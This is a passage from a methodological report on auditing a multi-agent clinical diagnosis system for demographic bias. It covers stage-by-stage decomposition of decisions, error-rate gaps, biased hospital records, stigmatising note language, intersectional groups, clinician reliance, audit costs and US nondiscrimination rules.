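Average confidence can also mislead. If a bias turns a cardiologist agent's least confident KEEP votes into abstentions, the average confidence of its remaining KEEP votes goes up. That average would then look better for the group that lost votes, so the auditor should always report it next to the vote shares.

Overrides are also hard to interpret. An arbitrator might accept fewer minority opinions for women because it requires more evidence, or because the specialists quoted weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues' stage measures for a tool-using agent have the same limit, since a gap at one stage does not show how much it contributed to the final answer. The auditor has to change one stage at a time to measure that contribution.

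### Crossing the stages

CAMP's stages are separate model calls, so an auditor can save the output of one stage and combine it with a different version of the note at the next. For example, the panel chosen for the man's version of a note could review the woman's version. Because the panel and its directives stay the same, any change in the votes would come from the version the specialists read.

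Let *Y* be the rate at which the system accepts a diagnosis. Four letters after it give the version used for assembly, voting, arbitration and the first judgement, in that order. *Y*(BAAA), for example, is the acceptance rate when the attending agent chooses the panel from version B and every other stage uses version A. The total difference, *Y*(AAAA) − *Y*(BBBB), is the sum of four terms:

- assembly: *Y*(AAAA) − *Y*(BAAA)
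- voting: *Y*(BAAA) − *Y*(BBAA)
- arbitration: *Y*(BBAA) − *Y*(BBBA)
- first judgement: *Y*(BBBA) − *Y*(BBBB)

The first judgement needs its own term because it decides the diagnoses on which most specialists abstain. Without it, the other three terms would not add up to the total. An audit can pair any first judgement with any panel, because CAMP's assembly prompt does not include the first judgement.

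In the earlier chest pain example, the man's version gets a panel with a cardiologist, and the woman's version gets a psychiatrist instead. Suppose the first judgement accepts acute coronary syndrome for the man and rejects it for the woman. Each specialist votes the same way for both versions, and there is no conflict to arbitrate, so the voting and arbitration terms are zero.

| Panel chosen from | First judgement from | KEEP–REFUSE–NEUTRAL | Committed decision |
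|---|---|---|---|
| Man's version | Man's version | 2–0–1 | Accept |
| Woman's version | Man's version | 1–0–2 | Accept |
| Man's version | Woman's version | 2–0–1 | Accept |
| Woman's version | Woman's version | 1–0–2 | Reject |

The total difference is 1, because the system accepts the diagnosis for the man and rejects it for the woman. If the auditor switches the panel first, the decision changes only when the first judgement is switched too, so the first-judgement term is 1 and the assembly term is 0. Switching the first judgement before the panel reverses these values, and each result is correct for its order.

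One solution is to average each term over all 24 possible orders, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In this example, assembly and the first judgement are each assigned half.

Two systems can have the same averages but need different corrections. Here, correcting either the panel or the first judgement would restore the woman's diagnosis. In another system, the diagnosis might depend on both being right. Each stage would again get half, but correcting only one would not restore the diagnosis. The auditor should therefore publish the results for each combination as well as the averages.

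Giving agents different demographic versions of the same note can also make their inputs contradict each other. If specialists who read the woman's version quote "a 58-year-old woman with chest pain", an arbitrator with the man's version cannot find that quote in the note. Under CAMP's arbitration prompt, the arbitrator must disregard claims it cannot verify, so it might discount good evidence because of a mismatch the audit created. The auditor has to edit the demographic words in any saved text to match the note that the next agent reads.

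Crossed runs also vary at random. The auditor can estimate this variation by exchanging saved panels or votes between two runs of the *same* version. If these exchanges change the final decision as often as exchanges between versions do, and the changes have no consistent direction, there is little evidence that the stage adds demographic bias.

### Error rates among real patients

Counterfactual versions show whether a label changes a decision, but not whether the system works equally well for the people who come to the hospital. For that, the auditor runs the unedited notes and measures the group performance gap in two error rates:

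miss rate = correct diagnoses rejected / all correct diagnoses

false acceptance rate = incorrect candidates accepted / all incorrect candidates.

Comparing how often each group receives a diagnosis would be less useful, because groups differ in age and illness. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* makes the same argument about hospital admission. It found marked differences in admission rates between combinations of race, ethnicity and gender in MIMIC-IV, so forcing a model to predict equal rates would make its predictions differ substantially from the actual rates.

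Error rates can also differ because one group has more conditions that are hard to diagnose. The auditor should compare patients with the same diagnosis when there are enough of them. If the gap disappears in that comparison, it comes from the groups' different mix of conditions, but the system still serves one group less well.

An auditor needs about 680 correct diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10% from one of 15%. CAMP's cases average 1.5 correct diagnoses, so each group needs about 450 patients, or somewhat more because errors for the same patient are correlated. A random sample of 2,000 cases should contain enough men and women, but not enough patients from smaller groups.

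### When the recorded diagnoses are biased

Both error rates treat the hospital's recorded diagnoses as correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have the same condition, and the hospital records it for 90 of the men and 70 of the women. A system that repeats the hospital's decisions has a miss rate of zero for both sexes. A system that recognises the condition in all 200 patients gets no credit for the 10 men and 30 women the hospital missed. If the test lists the condition as an incorrect candidate for those patients, it counts the system's correct answers as errors.

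In CAMP's test, the incorrect candidate diagnoses come from other patients, so a condition the hospital missed would get onto the candidate list only by chance, and usually would not be there. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether CAMP could correct the hospital's omissions.

*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of unequal testing at the hospital that supplied CAMP's notes. The study compared 94,320 emergency visits by Black and White patients matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage level.

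| Care received | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin test, for heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Hospital admission | 37.7% | 35.0% |

A second hospital, in Michigan, had similar differences. Chang and colleagues warn that fewer blood cultures may mean fewer recorded infections, and that a model trained on such records could learn to underestimate the risk for Black patients. Many developers make this worse by treating untested patients as if they don't have the condition. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about lactate tests for sepsis patients in intensive care.

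The differences are small once patients are matched. Matching reduced the gap in complete blood counts from 9.1 points to 1.7. For every 10,000 matched patients of each race, White patients had about 90 more blood cultures than Black patients. If one culture in ten led to a diagnosis, that would mean about nine more recorded infections. The study is good evidence of unequal testing but only indirect evidence of missed diagnoses. It also could not examine why doctors ordered each test, so it does not establish whether Black patients had too few tests or White patients had too many.

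The admission gap also matters because CAMP's test includes only patients with a hospital stay and a discharge summary. If Black patients had to be slightly sicker to be admitted, Black and White patients in the test with the same complaint would not be equally ill.

A counterfactual swap does not detect bias that comes from unequal testing or diagnosis, because both versions of a note have the same test results, missing tests and recorded diagnoses. A system could treat the two versions identically and still miss more illness in the group that received fewer tests.

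To check the answer key, clinicians who do not know each patient's demographic group could review a sample of charts and list any diagnoses the hospital missed. The auditor could also look for conditions that doctors found at a later visit but that were probably present earlier. Both checks would miss some cases, because a chart review cannot recover the result of a test that nobody ordered, and some patients go to another hospital or do not return.

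### Bias from building the test

Language models helped build CAMP's test set, and they could have introduced group differences before any agent read a note. Lu and colleagues used a model to extract the recorded diagnoses from each discharge summary. If the model missed more diagnoses in one group's notes, the reference list of diagnoses for that group would be less complete.

A model also removed cases in which the patient's history or medications revealed too much about the discharge diagnosis, which probably excluded many people admitted for a long-standing condition. The limit of three final diagnoses excluded patients with several illnesses, who are often older. The test may therefore overstate how well CAMP would perform for older patients in a hospital.

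Masking could make the remaining cases harder for some groups. A model blanked out phrases that revealed a diagnosis, and a later step blanked out any text that exactly matched a candidate diagnosis, including an incorrect one. If the model removed more of the useful clues from women's notes than from men's, CAMP would make more errors for women even if its agents were unbiased.

The auditor can measure the effect of each step with

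retention gap = cases kept / cases entering the step, group A − group B.

For masking, the equivalent measure is the difference between groups in the average share of words removed. A reviewer should also read a sample of masked notes from each group, because a word count does not show whether the removed words mattered. The auditor should make the demographic edits for counterfactual versions after masking. Otherwise, the masking model could remove different phrases from the two versions.

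### Which differences are clinically justified?

An audit should not require the same decision for every version of a case, because sex and age can be real evidence. Mastitis occurs mostly in women, and many diseases become more common with age.

Bellibatlu and colleagues deal with this by writing a registry before the audit. It lists which direction of difference is clinically defensible for each combination of attribute and task. Their program can also use a range of acceptable actions for each case, and a clinician outside the research team reviewed the draft ranges. Fixing these judgements in advance matters because someone who knows the results can find a medical explanation for almost any gap.

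Even when a system is right to give one group a higher probability of disease than another, the gap can be too large. Suppose a disease is twice as common in women as in men, and a woman has an 80% chance of having it given her clinical note, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the findings carry the same weight in both sexes, a man with the same note has odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance. The disease is more likely than not in both patients, so a system that accepted the diagnosis only for the woman would be overreacting to the difference in prevalence.

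Checking only whether each decision falls within an acceptable range can miss a disparity. In an ambiguous case, clinicians might regard both accepting and rejecting a diagnosis as reasonable. But if the system accepts most ambiguous diagnoses for men and rejects most of them for women, the pattern is a disparity even though each decision is defensible on its own. Bellibatlu and colleagues have defined a flip rate that counts only changes within the acceptable range, but they have not yet reported results for it.

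Age bias is difficult to test by changing the age in a patient's note. If an auditor changes "82-year-old" to "35-year-old" in a note that mentions retirement and forty years of high blood pressure, the note no longer makes sense. Small changes, such as 58 to 64, are more plausible. For larger differences, auditors can learn more by comparing error rates among real patients of different ages.

Race is seldom useful evidence for a diagnosis, but there are exceptions. Sickle cell disease, for example, is much more common among Black Americans than White Americans. The auditor can analyse such diagnoses separately so that they do not obscure racial differences in how the panel diagnoses conditions such as heart attacks.

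### Testing the wording of the note

Swapping the patient's race or sex in a note leaves proxies such as insurance, language and the clinician's tone unchanged, so the auditor has to vary each of these separately.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide a method for this in *Artificial Intolerance*. Experts wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 passages in each with wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. For instance, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same.

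All nine models chose less intensive care when they read the stigmatising versions. One of them, GPT-5.4, is also one of CAMP's backbones. Higher reasoning effort only partly reduced the effect, and having a model rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding helped less.

The study used 128 demographic variants of each case but only four cases, so it cannot show how large the effect would be across a hospital's patients. Some of the edits also changed the facts. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" is not quite the same as one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". An auditor who adapts the method to real notes should have clinicians confirm that both versions give the same medical information.

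*Echoes of Biases* (2023) found stigmatising language in 21.49% of notes in MIMIC-III, an earlier intensive-care database from the same Boston hospital, and found it slightly more often in Black patients' notes than in White patients' notes. Even if a model reacted to this language in the same way for everyone, the reaction would affect Black patients slightly more often.

The wording could affect a panel more than a single model, because the attending agent and all three specialists read the same sentence. Measuring each stage would show whether the wording changes the choice of specialists, the votes or only the arbitration.

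### Groups that overlap

A system can treat Black women differently even when its average results for race and for sex look equal. With eight versions, an auditor can measure this directly:

interaction = (Black women − White women) − (Black men − White men).

Suppose the system accepts a diagnosis for 70% of Black men and 70% of White women, but for 80% of White men and 80% of Black women. The average acceptance rate is then 75% for each race and each sex. The White rate minus the Black rate is 10 percentage points among men and −10 among women, so the interaction between race and sex is 20 percentage points.

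Comparing demographic groups is difficult when a sample of real patients includes few people from some groups. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports that 22.4% of emergency visits in its MIMIC-IV sample were by Black patients, 8.3% by Hispanic patients and 4.5% by Asian patients. At those rates, a random sample of 2,000 cases would include about 90 Asian patients, perhaps half of them women. The auditor should therefore choose a set number of patients from each group instead of sampling at random.

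However large its sample, an audit cannot measure bias against groups that the hospital did not record. MIMIC-IV stores race and ethnicity in one field with 33 different entries, and its main categories do not separate Black Hispanic patients from White Hispanic patients. The sex field contains only male and female, so it does not identify transgender patients, who were among the groups with the largest effects in some single-model audits.

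The comparison of committed decisions should not be limited to categories in the source records. Wang and colleagues limited their swaps this way, partly because other identities would have no recorded outcomes to compare with. The lack of outcomes is a good reason to avoid claims about accuracy for those groups, but an auditor can still test whether adding "transgender" to a note changes the decision.

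### The clinician who reads the output

In a hospital, a clinician would usually read the panel's output before acting on it. The clinician might correct a biased decision, accept it or add a bias of their own. The patient's care depends on the clinician's final decision, so an audit that measures only the panel's output is incomplete.

Suppose the panel misses a condition in 10% of men and 15% of women who have it. Clinicians then catch 40% of the missed cases in men but only 20% of those in women. Their review lowers the miss rate to 6% for men and 12% for women, but widens the gap from five percentage points to six.

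To measure this, the auditor could randomly assign clinicians to read different versions of the same case, with no clinician seeing two versions of one patient. The main result would be

reliance gap = wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs shown, version A − version B.

Some clinicians should also read the note without the panel's output. Their answers would show whether the system reduces or increases the disparity already present in clinicians' judgments.

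The auditor should test the explanations separately, because clinicians may rely too heavily on fluent reasoning. The auditor could show half of the clinicians only the final diagnoses, and show the other half the votes, quotes and arbitration as well. If the second group accepts more wrong answers, the detailed record is doing harm, even if it later helps someone investigate a complaint.

### What the audit would cost

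Running 1,000 cases in eight versions, with five repeats of each, would take about 620 million tokens at roughly 15,500 tokens per note (1,000 × 8 × 5 × 15,500).

| Part of the audit | Cases × versions × repeats | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Committed decisions | 1,000 × 8 × 5 | 620 million |
| One sham-attribute control | 1,000 × 1 × 5 | 78 million |
| Stage crossing for one pair of versions | 1,000 × 2 × 5, extra calls only | About 155 million |
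| Unedited notes of real patients | 2,000 × 1 × 1 | 31 million |

Stage crossing takes up to 24 model calls per case to test all 16 combinations, compared with up to 12 for running the two versions normally, six for each. Because the auditor can reuse saved outputs, the 24 calls need to produce only two first judgements, two panels, 12 specialist reviews and eight arbitrations. A script can then count the votes without further model calls.

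The audit would use about 880 million tokens. It would cost about $900 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, or about $9,000 at $10 per million. A model that writes long reasoning before each answer could cost several times more.

An auditor might make better use of the token budget by running 4,000 patients once in each version and repeating only 200 of them four more times, rather than using five repeats for every case. This would take about 595 million tokens, slightly fewer than the original plan, and would give a much better estimate of the average effect on new patients. The repeated cases would still provide an estimate of random variation at each stage.

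Human review would probably cost more than computation. If two clinicians each reviewed 500 charts at 15 minutes per chart, the review would take 250 hours in total, not counting work on the registry of justified differences or the study of how clinicians use the output.

### Legal duties

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal funding. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024), the implementing rule, applies this to any tool that supports clinical decisions, which would include CAMP if a covered hospital used it. As of July 2026, the rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It does not prescribe a particular audit. A court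 struck down the wider rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force. In July 2026, the US health department, HHS, ended liability under its Title VI rules for unintentional practices that have unequal effects by race, colour or national origin. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, so audit results could matter in an investigation. Medical-device rules and the EU's AI Act may impose further duties.
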